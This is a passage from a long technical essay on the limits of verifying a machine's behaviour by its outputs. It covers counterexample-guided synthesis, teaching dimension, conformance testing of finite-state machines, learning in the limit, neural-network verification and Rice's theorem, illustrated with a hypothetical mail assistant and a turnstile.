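Programmers use the same loop to generate software. In *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis*, a solver proposes a program that fits all the examples so far, and a verification tool searches for an input on which the program violates a formal specification. Any such input becomes the next example, and the process ends when the tool proves that none exists.

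Jha and Seshia state a theorem about this loop for the case where there are finitely many candidate programs and only one is correct. Let M(H) be the number of examples the loop needs for the hardest target. The theorem says that

M(H) ≥ TD(H)

where TD(H) is the teaching dimension. Their proof treats the examples that the loop uses for each target as a teaching set, and for the hardest target no teaching set is smaller than TD(H).

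The class in which the assistant either always sends or makes one exception violates this bound. Suppose the machine first proposes "always send". If that is the target, the user says "yes" and gives no corrections. If there is an exception, the user points to it, and only one candidate remains. So one correction is enough for any target, even though the teaching dimension is 1,048,576.

The proof fails because the loop's examples need not form a teaching set. When the user says "yes" to "always send", the machine hasn't seen any examples, and all the other candidates still fit. Only the "yes" rules them out. The theorem holds if the examples alone must single out the target. Kumar and colleagues prove that it also holds for a machine that might propose the remaining candidates in any order. The worst case for such a machine is exactly the teaching dimension, even with the most helpful counterexamples,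 because it might propose every possible exception before it gets to "always send". If the machine follows the best fixed order of preference, the worst case falls to the recursive teaching dimension, which is 1 for this class.

### What a justified "yes" costs

The user still has to check the million examples missing from the count. A user who sees only inputs and outputs can be sure of a "yes" only if the corrections and approvals together contain a teaching set for the target. Jha and Seshia's bound therefore holds for this kind of user if it counts checks as well as corrections.

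In other classes, a justified "yes" takes few examples. For the three-feature list, the four-example teaching set described earlier consists of the one best correction and three further checks.

In program synthesis, a verification tool can prove that a program is correct, but only relative to a written specification. Jha and Seshia note that a human sometimes takes the tool's place. A person who has only an intention in mind has no specification to prove the program against, and has to rely on something else, such as tests or a random sample.

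Jha and Seshia's results for infinite classes include a case where the verifier can answer "yes" to a wrong program. Suppose the assistant should send messages only up to a certain size, and its present limit is too high. All its mistakes then involve messages larger than any it should send, so a verifier that checks only inputs no larger than the correct examples it has seen will never find one. A user who tries only messages of familiar sizes would have the same problem. Asking the verifier for the smallest possible counterexample doesn't help either. They prove that the loop can learn exactly the same classes of programs with smallest counterexamples as with arbitrary ones.

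### Predicting the number of corrections

A developer may want to know in advance how many corrections a behavior will take. Jha and Seshia's result that minimizing the number of queries is NP-hard is relevant, but its proof, like their lower bound, assumes that the job is finished only when the counterexamples single out the target. The proof shows that finding the smallest such set of counterexamples is hard, but a machine that happens to propose the right program first needs no counterexamples.

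The difficulty of computing the Littlestone dimension depends on how the candidate class is described. If the class is given as a program that takes a candidate and a situation and returns the candidate's answer, computing the dimension is PSPACE-complete, as Manurangsi notes, and therefore at least as hard as every problem in NP. If the class is given as a complete table of answers, known methods take time on the order of n^(log n), where n is the size of the table. That grows more slowly than an exponential, but for n = 2^20 and logarithms to base 2 it is a 121-digit number.

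Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, based an argument about language models on this difficulty. They treat a model's response to a request that its developers have restricted as a series of predictions about which tokens belong in a safe answer. The candidates are the safe answers that the model learned in training, and the Littlestone dimension of this set is the fewest mistakes that any learner can guarantee. Manurangsi and Rubinstein (2017), in *Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension*, had proved that no efficient method can even approximate that dimension, assuming the randomized Exponential Time Hypothesis. Spelda and Stritecky conclude that alignment can be unpredictable, and that this may help safety because attackers can't predict how to break a model's alignment either.

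The assumption, known as the Exponential Time Hypothesis, turned out to be false. It said that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, must grow exponentially with the number of variables. In October 2026, OpenAI published a faster algorithm with a machine-checked proof. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another. Manurangsi and Rubinstein's theorem therefore no longer supports the argument. Its conclusion may still be true, since the failure of the hypothesis doesn't make its implications false, as Lance Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. *Inapproximability of Euclidean Steiner Tree* (2026) poses as an open question how many of the affected lower bounds can be recovered from weaker assumptions.

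An earlier hardness result for the Littlestone dimension relies on a separate assumption, so it doesn't automatically fail if the other assumption is false. Manurangsi proved in 2022 that no polynomial-time method can approximate the dimension within any constant factor if the Planted Clique Hypothesis is true. That hypothesis says that no fast algorithm can tell a purely random network from one in which someone has hidden a large group of points that are all connected to each other.

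Even if approximation is hard in general, that is a weak reason to conclude that alignment is unpredictable. Hardness results concern methods that must work for every possible table. As *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* points out, they don't rule out simple formulas for structured classes such as intervals. Lists of required features have dimension n, which can be found without searching a table. Spelda and Stritecky would have to show that sets of safe answers lack any such structure. Any finite class that someone can count also has a rough upper limit, log2 of the number of candidates. And the dimension describes the best possible learner in the worst case, so a developer couldn't use it to predict how many mistakes a particular model will make.

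### A language model that repairs its own output

*Counterexamples as Feedback for Agent Self-Correction* (Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy, 2026) tested the loop of proposals and objections on a language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview. In each of 30 tasks, the model read a short English description and wrote a *regular expression*, a pattern that specifies which strings of text match. A program that had the correct pattern took the human's role. It tested each proposal on 12 strings that should match and 12 that shouldn't, then showed the model up to two strings the proposal had wrongly rejected and up to two it had wrongly accepted.

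Within four attempts, the model solved 27 of the 30 tasks. It solved eight when given only a general request to correct itself, seven when told only how many tests it had failed, and five without feedback. The gap fits the theoretical difference between a bare "no" and a counterexample.

In a longer run with up to seven attempts per task, the model passed all 24 tests on every task within six attempts. It made 80 attempts in all, so there were 50 rounds of correction, with at most 200 counterexamples. The program made 1,920 checks. The revisions fixed 311 test cases and broke 99 that had been right. Even a consistent learner can break such cases if it hasn't seen them as examples.

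In this experiment, "yes" meant only that a pattern had passed 24 tests. To check those answers, Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy searched for further mistakes among up to 320 strings at a time, chosen to lie close to the patterns and their descriptions. The model received up to four new counterexamples and had one chance to repair its answer, and this cycle could run twice. A final search found no mistakes in 23 of the 30 patterns but found some in the other seven, so at least seven of the original "yes" answers had been wrong.

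The 23 survivors may also contain errors, since each search covered a limited set of strings. For standard regular expressions, an algorithm can decide whether two patterns match the same strings, and Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy propose adding this comparison where possible. A "yes" would then be reliable, but only because the program has the correct pattern to compare with.

One task asked for text that "contains 'dog', a character, or a numeral". The model's first accepted pattern matched any text containing "dog" and any single character other than a space. After the extra search, the model narrowed this to the word "dog" on its own or a single letter, digit or underscore. The counterexamples came from the stored pattern, and they led the model away from the plain meaning of the description.

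## How many tests show that a system matches its specification

At least seven of the 30 regular expressions that Gemini wrote passed 24 tests but were still wrong. The theory of *conformance testing* describes when a finite set of tests can rule out errors that the tests miss. The tester has a complete written specification but can observe the implementation only from outside. The tester feeds in sequences of inputs and compares the outputs with the specified ones. The aim is to conclude that the implementation matches the specification on every possible sequence, including the infinitely many untested ones.

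### A turnstile with two states

*New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager and Melse, 2025) gives the example of a turnstile with two states and two inputs, a coin and a push on the bar.

| State | Coin | Push |
|---|---|---|
| Locked (start) | No response, becomes unlocked | "Locked", stays locked |
| Unlocked | No response, stays unlocked | "Free", becomes locked |

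This is a *Mealy machine*, a finite automaton that produces an output for each input. A test is a sequence of inputs applied from the starting state, and an implementation passes if all its outputs are right. For a coin followed by a push, the right outputs are no response and then "free". A coin never gets a visible response, so only a later push can show whether it worked.

The tester can't see which state the implementation is in or how many states it has. For example, a faulty turnstile might let someone through for free after every third coin, and it would need extra states to count the coins.

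### Why no finite suite is complete without assumptions

No finite test suite can rule out every faulty turnstile. If a suite's longest test has N inputs, a turnstile with a hidden counter could follow the specification for the first N inputs after a reset and give a wrong output on the next one. It would pass every test, because none is long enough to reach the fault.

Vaandrager and Melse open their paper with this argument, which holds no matter who chose the tests or how cleverly. The faulty machine can be quite ordinary. If the longest test has 1,000 inputs, a counter with about 2,000 states is enough.

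A tester who wants a guarantee therefore has to exclude some implementations in advance. The *fault domain* is the set of machines that the tester still considers possible. A test suite is complete for a fault domain if every machine in the domain that passes all the tests is equivalent to the specification.

Even when programs are restricted to a very simple form, a finite set of tests may not be enough to show that one is correct. Romanik and Vitter, in *Using Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension to Analyze the Testing Complexity of Program Segments*, consider programs that consist of a single if-then-else statement with one simple calculation in each branch. One of these programs returns x + 2 if 0 is less than 3 and x − 3 otherwise, so it returns x + 2 for every x. Suppose it is tested on a finite set of numbers, the largest of which is m. Another program of the same form returns x + 2 up to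 m and x − 2 above it, so it passes all the tests but is wrong on every number larger than m. Programs in this class are only a few lines long, but there are infinitely many of them because they can contain any number as a constant.

Limiting the number of states helps because it leaves finitely many possible machines. The table for a two-state turnstile has four cells, each with three possible outputs and two possible next states, so there are 6^4 = 1,296 ways to fill it in. One test for each wrong table would be enough, and a well-designed suite needs far fewer.

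### The W-method

The *W-method*, which Vasilevskii in 1973 and Chow in 1978 discovered independently, builds complete test suites for this kind of fault domain. The tester knows the specification and assumes that the implementation has at most e more states than the specification. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (Larrauri and Bloem, 2022) describes the construction in three stages.

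1. For each state of the specification, choose a sequence of inputs that leads there. For the turnstile, the empty sequence leads to the locked state and one coin leads to the unlocked state.
2. After each of these sequences, try every continuation of up to e + 1 inputs.
3. End each test with inputs that tell the specification's states apart. For the turnstile, one push is enough, because the output is "locked" in one state and "free" in the other.

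If the implementation has no extra states (e = 0), the suite consists of PP, CCP and CPP, where C is a coin and P is a push, once we drop tests that are the beginnings of others. These three tests have eight inputs in total and rule out all 1,295 wrong tables.

*Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (Kruger, Junges and Rot, 2024) gives a proof for the method that explains why the continuations must have e + 1 inputs. If the specification has n states and the implementation passes, the sequences from stage 1 must lead the implementation to n different states, because those states respond differently to the endings from stage 3. At most e states then remain. Until all of them have been reached, some input from a state already reached must lead to a new one, so e further inputs are enough to reach them all. The last input is for testing every transition out of every state, and the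 ending checks that the transition led to a state that responds as it should. If every transition passes, the implementation also responds correctly to all longer sequences.

Larrauri and Bloem give the number of tests as, at most, on the order of

n² × |I|^(e+1)

where |I| is the number of inputs the machine accepts. One factor of n comes from the sequences that reach each state, and the other from the endings, since telling n states apart can take n − 1 different ones. The remaining factor counts the continuations. It doubles with each extra state for a machine with two inputs, and grows tenfold for a machine with ten.

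For the turnstile, the actual suites are somewhat smaller than the formula allows.

| Extra states allowed | n² × \|I\|^(e+1) | Tests in the suite | Inputs in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| 10 | 8,192 | 3,072 | 38,912 |
| 30 | 8,589,934,592 | 3,221,225,472 | About 105 billion |

This is very efficient relative to the number of possible tables. With ten extra states, there are about 2 × 10^37 ways to fill in the table, and 3,072 tests rule out every one that behaves wrongly. At one test per second, those tests would take 51 minutes, but the suite for thirty extra states would take about 102 years.

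Vaandrager and Melse point out that each additional yes/no variable in a program can double its number of states. Just four such variables could give the turnstile 32 states, thirty more than its specification has. They are therefore somewhat surprised by the interest in test suites that assume a small limit on extra states, since a tester who can't see inside the system usually has no sensible way to justify that limit.

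Smetsers, Moerman and colleagues (2016), in *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing*, also call the limit hard or even impossible to determine in practice. They used a learning algorithm to build models of 18 programs from a verification contest, and tested the models on sequences drawn at random from a variant of the W-method. Separately, they ran a fuzzer, a tool that repeatedly changes inputs at random and keeps the changes that make new parts of the code run. On nine of the programs, the fuzzer found no mistake that the tests had missed. On the other nine, where the task was to find reachable error states, it found more of them than learning and testing did, but it sometimes missed states that they had found. The fuzzer had an advantage because it had information about which code ran, which a tester outside the system lacks.

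### Combination locks

Better test design can't get rid of the exponential growth. Edward Moore showed why in 1956 with the example of a combination lock. Suppose the specification describes a device with ten buttons that never opens. A faulty device opens when someone enters a secret six-digit code, and returns to its starting state after any wrong digit. The faulty device needs six states to track how many correct digits have been entered, from zero to five. The specification needs only one, so the faulty device has five extra states.

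There are 10^6, or one million, possible codes, and each gives a different faulty device. A device opens on an input only if the last six inputs were its code, so each input can expose at most one faulty device. A complete test suite therefore needs at least a million inputs. The W-method's formula also gives a million (1² × 10^6). For a twelve-step lock, the minimum would be a trillion.

Larrauri and Bloem note that the W-method's suite size is optimal in the worst case. Later methods often produce much smaller suites in experiments, mostly by cutting down on the endings.

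### Limiting distance instead of size

In 1964, the testing theorist Frederick Hennie wrote that more work was needed before testers could allow for an appreciable increase in the number of states. The W-method didn't solve this, since its test suites grow exponentially with the number of extra states. Vaandrager and Melse solve it by making a different assumption.

Let A be a set of input sequences, typically one for each state of the specification. The tester assumes that every state of the implementation can be reached by some sequence in A followed by at most k more inputs. This assumption limits how far the implementation's states can be from those that A reaches, but sets no separate limit on how many states there are.

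A suite is *k-A-complete* if it exposes every faulty machine that meets this assumption, and also every machine in which two different sequences in A lead to equivalent states. Machines of the second kind can be arbitrarily large, but they are easy to expose because the specification requires those states to respond differently. Vaandrager and Melse prove that a k-A-complete suite also exposes every faulty machine with up to k extra states, so the new guarantee includes the old one.

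The new fault domain can be much larger than the old one. For the turnstile with k = 10, it includes machines with up to 3,071 states, where the old one stopped at 12. Vaandrager and Melse also give the example of a model of the FreeBSD operating system's TCP server, which handles internet connections. The model has 55 states and 13 inputs. With k = 2, the old fault domain stops at 57 states, while the new one includes machines with up to 9,309.

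This stronger guarantee requires no extra tests. Vaandrager and Melse proved that several existing methods, including the W-method, already produced k-A-complete suites. But three other well-known methods, H, SPY and SPYH, don't always do so.

The turnstile shows how a shortcut can lose the stronger guarantee. For one extra state, the W-method gives six tests: CCCP, CCPP, CPCP, CPPP, PCP and PPP. A suite from the SPYH-method has five, because it replaces CPCP and PCP with the single test PCPCP. This is safe if the turnstile has at most three states, because the tests then establish that pushing a locked turnstile leaves it in its starting state, so running CPCP after that push is the same as running it from the start. Vaandrager and Melse constructed a faulty turnstile with five states, all within one input of the familiar ones, that passes all five tests but gives a wrong output on CPCP,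 which is one of the W-method's tests.

The assumption about distance can also be false. The six-digit lock satisfies it only if k is at least 5, because its last state is five correct digits from the start. For the turnstile with a hidden counter, the farthest state is as many steps away as the counter is long. The test suites still grow exponentially with k, so a tester can't just choose a large k to be safe.

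Vaandrager and Melse do not settle how often faults in real systems fall within the new domains for small k. They cite one encouraging experiment by Hübner and colleagues, who planted bugs in a speed monitor and an airbag controller. Test suites from the W-method and a variant of it detected faults significantly better than conventional random testing, even when the faulty systems were outside the fault domain for which the suites were complete.

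### Smaller suites from knowledge about the system

Testers can also shrink a suite by assuming more about how the system works. Kruger and colleagues give the example of a coffee machine whose four inputs are a one-euro coin and buttons for coffee, espresso and tea. Coffee costs one euro, espresso costs two, and the tea button never produces anything. A learning algorithm has produced a model in which a second coin has no effect, but the real machine serves two coffees after two coins. With two extra states allowed, the W-method gives 112 tests for this model. If the tester assumes that the espresso and tea buttons aren't needed to reach new states, and leaves them out of the middle of each test, only 12 tests remain, and this smaller suite still finds the mistake.

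The saving depends on an assumption that a tester can't check from outside, as Kruger and colleagues acknowledge. If pressing "tea" put the machine into some faulty state, the 12 tests could miss it. Their practical solution is to combine several reduced suites, each based on a different assumption, and draw more tests from the suites that have already found mistakes.

*Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* (Kruger, Junges and Rot, 2026) assumes that errors are permanent, so once the system has reported an error, it reports nothing else. Many network protocols behave this way after closing a connection. A test can then stop at the first error without losing information. Stopping there shortens a suite of seven tests from 18 inputs to 11 for a toy version of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. If the tester also has a correct list of which input sequences don't lead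 to errors, a single test with two inputs is enough.

These reductions matter because tests account for most of the interactions when an algorithm learns an automaton from a real system. In Kruger and colleagues' experiments, limited knowledge about errors made learning about ten times as efficient, and strong but realistic knowledge improved efficiency by several orders of magnitude. They prove that the shortened suites remain complete for systems that fit the assumptions, but the two-input test would guarantee nothing if the list were incorrect.

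Larrauri and Bloem use knowledge about a system's surroundings instead. If a component gets all its inputs from another component whose design is known, the tester needs to try only the sequences that the other component can produce. Their algorithms handled combined systems with up to a thousand states. But a component that passes may still behave incorrectly if someone later connects it to something else.

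*Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues, 2026) generalizes the W-method to nondeterministic automata, which can follow several paths at once and accept a sequence if any path does, and to weighted automata, which assign a number to each sequence. Both kinds give the same answer every time for a given sequence, so these two applications don't cover a system that may answer the same input differently between runs.

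### A complete suite is a teaching set

A complete test suite and a teaching set, the examples that single out one behavior, are the same thing under different names. Let U be a fault domain that includes the specification S. Take any set of tests T, and label each test with the outputs that S gives:

Z = {(t, S(t)) : t in T}

A machine passes the suite T exactly when it agrees with every labeled example in Z. The suite is complete for the fault domain U exactly when S is the only behavior in U that agrees with all of Z, or U(Z) = {S} if equivalent machines count as one. This condition defines a teaching set for S, with U as the candidate class. The smallest complete suite therefore has TD(S, U) tests, the size of the smallest teaching set.

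The combination lock and the mail assistant that sends everything with at most one exception are hard to test for the same reason. "Never opens" and "always send" each have a million alternatives, and each alternative differs from the rule in a different single case, so a test can rule out only one of them.

The W-method produces a teaching set, but not necessarily the smallest. For a turnstile with at most two states, the single test PPCCPP is enough. The first two pushes give "locked" and the third gives "free", so the first push must have left the turnstile in its starting state. If the first coin had left it there too, the second coin would have done the same, and the third push couldn't have given "free". So the first coin unlocks the turnstile and the second changes nothing. The last push gives "locked", so the third push must have locked the bar. These six outputs fill in the whole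 table.

The smallest number of tests is therefore one, but a person would still have to check six outputs. Because tests vary in length, the number of inputs is a better measure of human effort than the number of tests. A single test for the six-digit lock would need at least a million inputs.

Romanik (1992), in *Approximate Testing and Learnability*, studied tests that distinguish a target from every candidate that differs from it by more than a chosen amount, and found that such testing corresponds closely to learning from a helpful teacher. Romanik and Vitter define a "test set" for a program in almost the same words as a teaching set, and the "testing complexity" of a class of programs in the same way as its teaching dimension. They prove that a class of n programs has a testing complexity of at most n − 1, which is also Goldman and Kearns's upper limit on the teaching dimension. For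 programs that compute polynomials of degree at most d, the testing complexity is d + 1, because that many points determine the polynomial.

*On the Correspondence Between Conformance Testing and Regular Inference* (Berg, Grinchtein and colleagues, 2005) makes the link between testing and learning explicit for finite-state machines. Assuming the implementation has no more states than a given machine, a set of observations is a complete test suite for that machine if and only if the machine is the only one of minimal size that a learner could infer from them. Berg and colleagues call the general idea "kind of obvious", but they show that it extends to the details of existing algorithms. When Angluin's L* algorithm proposes a machine, the table of answers it has collected is a W-method suite for that machine, with e = 0.

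In the earlier example of the assistant that deletes old mail, the ten answers and one correction given to L* already rule out every other automaton with up to three states. A user who knew that three states were enough to describe the intended rule could say "yes" without checking anything else. A user who didn't know this would have to rule out every larger automaton that fits the same answers before saying "yes".

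### When the specification is in someone's head

In the W-method, the tester uses the written specification's diagram to find which sequences reach each state and which endings tell the states apart. A computer then uses the specification to work out the right output for every test. Someone correcting an AI system usually has no such diagram. They judge outputs one at a time and may be unable to say how many states the intended rule has. If they had a complete specification, they could give it to the machine directly, and the tests would only have to show that the machine follows it.

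Berg and colleagues describe this as the difference between a checking problem and a synthesis problem. If the implementation has no extra states, a tester with an n-state model can build a suite with on the order of n² × |I| tests. A learner without a model needs on the order of n³ × |I| answers, plus a source of counterexamples, which Berg and colleagues call the true bottleneck of automata learning. They suggest approximating that source with a conformance suite that allows for extra states, but the size of the suite again grows exponentially with the number of extra states.

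Under that suggestion, the machine's proposed behavior serves as the specification, and the tests show whether the person's intention differs from it. The machine can therefore choose the tests, using the states of its own proposal, and the person doesn't have to draw a diagram. But the fault domain is now a set of possible intentions, so to trust a complete suite, the person has to know that their intention needs at most e more states than the machine's proposal, or that all the intention's states lie close to those of the proposal.

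The person must also supply the right answer to every test. A computer can run the 3,072 turnstile tests for ten extra states almost instantly, but a person who spends ten seconds on each would need eight and a half hours. The suite for thirty extra states would take that person about a thousand years.

The lower bounds carry over more easily than the methods. The argument about combination locks applies to anyone who judges a system only by its outputs and can't rule out the million locks in advance, even if no one has written down a specification.

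## Whether every finite search leaves possible mistakes

No finite test suite exposes every faulty turnstile, because a fault can always lie deeper than the longest test. Results like this suggest a general argument that no amount of human checking can establish that a machine does what its user wants:

1. A human makes only finitely many checks.
2. For any finite set of checks, some wrong candidate gives the right output on all of them.
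3. The human sees only the machine's inputs and outputs.
4. A specification is complete only if the machine's behavior agrees with the target in every situation.
5. Therefore, no human search can establish that a specification is complete.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. If a machine passes every check, then by premise 2 some wrong candidate would have passed too, and by premise 3 the human has no other evidence to tell the two apart.

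### Becoming right without knowing it

Premise 1 is true of any single search, but people who use a machine every day can keep correcting it for as long as it makes mistakes. The theorist E. Mark Gold studied learners that receive information forever. In the abstract of a 1967 paper, reproduced in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, Gold calls a class of languages learnable if some algorithm eventually settles permanently on the right guess for each language in the class. Theorists call this *identification in the limit*. *Probabilistic Inductive Inference* gives a version for functions, which suits the mail assistant better. The learner receives f(0), f(1) and so on, proposes a program after each value, and must eventually settle permanently on one that computes f.

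Suppose the assistant's risk scores are whole numbers with no maximum, and the user wants either a cutoff at some score or everything sent. The assistant sends everything until the user first says "hold", then adopts the highest cutoff that fits the examples. Each further "hold" lowers the cutoff. Only finitely many scores lie between the first held message and the right cutoff, so the corrections must end. If every score eventually appears, the assistant will settle permanently on the right rule, whichever one the user had in mind.

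But if the user wants everything sent, no one can ever be sure that the assistant has learned this, because even after a million approvals, a cutoff just above the highest score so far would still fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) makes the same point about an ornithologist who asks whether all ravens are black. If the ornithologist says "yes" after the first black raven and switches to "no" after seeing a raven of another color, the final answer will be right, but the ornithologist may never know that the current answer is final.

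In this theory, a claim is *refutable* if some finite set of observations would prove it false whenever it is false, and *verifiable* if some finite set would prove it true whenever it is true. "All ravens are black" is refutable but not verifiable. When there are infinitely many situations, "the assistant is right in every situation" is also refutable but not verifiable, while "the assistant makes a mistake somewhere" is verifiable but not refutable. A finite search can therefore prove that the assistant makes a mistake, but it can't prove that the assistant makes none.

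That isn't a reason to withhold approval forever. If all ravens are black, an ornithologist who refuses to go beyond the evidence will never conclude that they are. The encyclopedia also discusses Nelson Goodman's invented color "grue", which applies to things examined before some time t if they are green and to all other things if they are blue. Similarly, a turnstile with a hidden counter works properly up to some step and then goes wrong. Someone who believes that emeralds are green until a blue one turns up will settle on the truth whether all emeralds are green or all are grue. If they are all green, someone who always expects the next one to be blue will never settle on the truth. By this standard, a user who provisionally trusts a machine that has passed every check, and stays ready to object, does better than one who keeps assuming that the next check will reveal a fault.

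### Knowing when to stop

*Finite identification* is a stricter standard. The learner may make only one guess, and it must be right. Baccini, Christoff and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?*, say the learner must know with certainty that its guess is true. They adapt a 1992 theorem by Mukouchi on when finite identification is possible. Every possibility must have a *definite finite tell-tale set*, a finite set of true observations that fits no other possibility.

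If the observations are labeled examples, a definite finite tell-tale set is a finite teaching set. For the unlimited risk score, every cutoff still has a teaching set of two examples, but "always send" has no finite teaching set. With "always send" in the class, the assistant can learn the class only in the limit. If a user could exclude that rule in advance, the assistant could determine when it had identified the correct rule.

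Jha and Seshia, citing Lange and Zilles, report that learning from equivalence questions coincides with identification in the limit from positive and negative examples, while learning from questions about single inputs coincides with finite identification from such examples. A machine limited to questions about single inputs has to work out for itself when the answers leave only one candidate. A machine that uses equivalence questions proposes whole behaviors and can rely on a person to confirm the right one, but that person needs a way to tell that it is right.

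Eventual success also depends on which examples the user gives. Gold found that a learner can identify every context-sensitive language, a very broad class, if it is told whether each string belongs to the language. If it sees only strings that do belong, it can't identify even all the regular languages, which are those that finite automata recognize.

Whether a learner can find the right rule also depends on how it responds to examples. Baccini and colleagues study learners that change as little as possible. Suppose an assistant is deciding whether to send mail to colleagues only, to customers only, or to both, and the user shows it only messages that should go out. The assistant ranks the three rules. After each example, it moves the highest-ranked rule that fits the example to the top and leaves the rest of the order alone. If "both" starts at the top, the assistant will never learn that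 the user wants only colleagues, because every example fits "both". If "both" starts at the bottom, the assistant will never learn that the user wants both, because each example puts one of the narrower rules at the top. A learner that also starts with "both" at the bottom but discards every rule that conflicts with an example can learn any of the three.

It helps that people can give "hold" corrections as well as "send" corrections. Baccini and colleagues prove that when there are finitely many possibilities, even the learner that changes as little as possible succeeds with positive and negative examples, given a suitable initial ranking. They also show that some of their results fail when the examples may contain errors.

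### Limits on what can go wrong

Premise 2 is false for many candidate classes. Four examples leave only one possible list of required features, and three tests rule out every faulty turnstile with at most two states. In any finite class, one well-chosen check per wrong candidate is enough to rule them all out. So whether some wrong candidate always survives depends on which candidates the human has already excluded, and the human needs a reason to exclude them.

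Checks alone can't provide those grounds, because a machine outside the assumed class may pass every check that a machine inside it would pass. The grounds usually come from knowing how the machine was built. If the assistant's program only compares each message with a stored list of features, for example, it can't have a hidden counter. But a user who knows this has seen more than inputs and outputs, so premise 3 no longer holds either.

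Good behavior doesn't reveal such a structure. The philosopher Clark Glymour argued in 1994 that some theories of how the mind divides into modules predict the same response to every stimulus, so no amount of that kind of evidence could decide between them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also considered richer evidence, such as pairs of patients with brain damage, one of whom understands spoken but not written words and the other the reverse. Two machines that always respond alike are equally good for a user who cares only about behavior, but the user can't infer from a long run of correct responses that a machine has the simple internal structure that would make those responses conclusive.

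Limiting the inputs also defeats premise 2. The mail assistant can face only 1,048,576 situations. At one check a second, a person working nonstop could go through them all in about 12 days and rule out every wrong candidate. With 100 yes/no features, the same job would take about 4 × 10^22 years, or 40 trillion years for a computer making a billion checks a second.

This method also requires the assistant to treat a situation the same way every time. If its answer can depend on the previous message, the user has to check every pair of situations. There are about 1.1 trillion pairs, and checking one per second would take about 35,000 years.

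Engineers often search only up to a certain size. Jha and Seshia give the example of *bounded model checking*, which looks for runs of a system that break a rule, but only among runs shorter than a chosen limit. Such a search can miss a fault that takes longer to appear. If a filter rejects every input above the limit before it reaches the machine, a full search below the limit covers everything that can happen in use, but the machine can no longer handle longer inputs.

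A language model with a limit on the length of its input is also a finite function, provided that it doesn't choose its answers at random, or that the random choices count as part of the input. It turns each permitted input into an answer of limited length by a fixed procedure that always finishes, so someone could in principle write out the whole table and compare it with the intended answers. The obstacle is the size of the table rather than undecidability. If the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5,000 inputs of exactly 1,000 tokens. That number has 5,001 digits, while the number of situations for the assistant with 100 features has 31.

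### What inspection adds

Someone who can look inside the machine may not need to test every input. Suppose the mail assistant scores each message by giving 1 point each for a known recipient, a read draft and scanned attachments, and 0.01 points for each of the other 17 features. It sends the message if the total is above 2.5. A message with all three important features scores at least 3, so the assistant sends it. A message that lacks even one of them scores at most 2 + 0.17 = 2.17, so the assistant doesn't send it. These two calculations prove that the assistant follows the intended rule in all 1,048,576 situations.

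Tools for verifying neural networks can work in a similar way. They start with a range of possible inputs and calculate, layer by layer, a range that must contain each unit's output. These ranges tend to get looser with each layer, until they no longer prove anything. A tool can avoid this by considering cases separately. The most common kind of unit outputs zero for negative input and leaves positive input unchanged, so each unit gives two cases, and 300 units give up to 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, combinations.

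Good tools rule out most of these combinations without examining them. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 such units each, but they also proved that the general problem is NP-complete. Later tools handle much larger networks, usually by proving narrower properties, such as that small changes to one picture don't change the label the network gives it.

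Understanding how a network does its task can shorten a proof of its accuracy. Jason Gross and colleagues showed this in 2024 with 151 small transformers, the type of network that language models use. They had trained each one to pick the largest of a few numbers. Running a model on every possible input gives its exact accuracy but takes the most computation. Proofs that relied on the model's internal mechanism took less computation but guaranteed a lower accuracy, partly because a proof must allow for the worst combined effect of all the small unexplained irregularities in the weights. These models are tiny compared with a deployed language model, which has billions of weights, and a programmer could write their task in a single line of code.

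As in program synthesis, a proof needs a written specification. In the example with the scores, the specification was the list of three features. A user who can't supply a specification can still inspect the machine to learn exactly what it does, but must judge whether that is what they intended.

A learner gets weaker help from watching a machine's computation without analyzing it. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (2026) describes work by Peng and colleagues, who added records of the accepting machine's computation to Gold's model. Learners could then identify languages in the limit across the whole Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks grammars from regular ones up to those as powerful as any computer program. *Flood and Harvest* (2026) describes a related 2025 result by Papazov and Flammarion, who found that information about a computation, such as a bound on its running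 time, can make computable functions learnable in the limit when inputs and outputs alone don't. These results show that a learner can eventually succeed where it otherwise couldn't, but they don't give it a way to know when it has finished.

### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, published in 1953, shows that no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. This is true even with full access to each program's code, so the theorem is separate from the limits on black-box testing. People sometimes cite it as proof that nobody can verify an AI system, but it only rules out a method that works for every program.

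Suppose a tool could decide for any program whether it ever forwards a password. To find out whether some program P ever stops, you could write a new program that runs P with its outgoing mail blocked and then forwards a password. The new program forwards the password only if P stops, so you could use the tool to decide whether P stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program, so the tool can't exist.

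The theorem shows that no single procedure can accept every program, always finish and always be right. It is still possible to prove something about one particular program, or to build a tool that sometimes returns "don't know". A developer can also use only programs that come with a proof, or write programs only in a restricted form that a tool can fully analyze. The theorem doesn't apply to properties of the code itself, such as whether it has more than 1,000 lines.

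Requiring every answer to arrive within a time limit doesn't remove the difficulty if there are infinitely many inputs. For example, a program could respond to message number n by running another program, P, for n steps and forwarding a password if P has stopped by then. It always answers, but finding out whether it will ever forward a password is as hard as finding out whether P stops. With finitely many inputs and a time limit, the question becomes decidable because a tool can run every case, so the theorem doesn't apply to a language model with bounded inputs and outputs. If an assistant can write unlimited notes and read them back later, it may be able to carry out any computation, and then the theorem can apply again.

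A decidable question may still be impossible to answer in practice, because someone who builds a system can hide a fault so well that finding it would take an infeasible amount of computation.

### Asking for less than agreement everywhere

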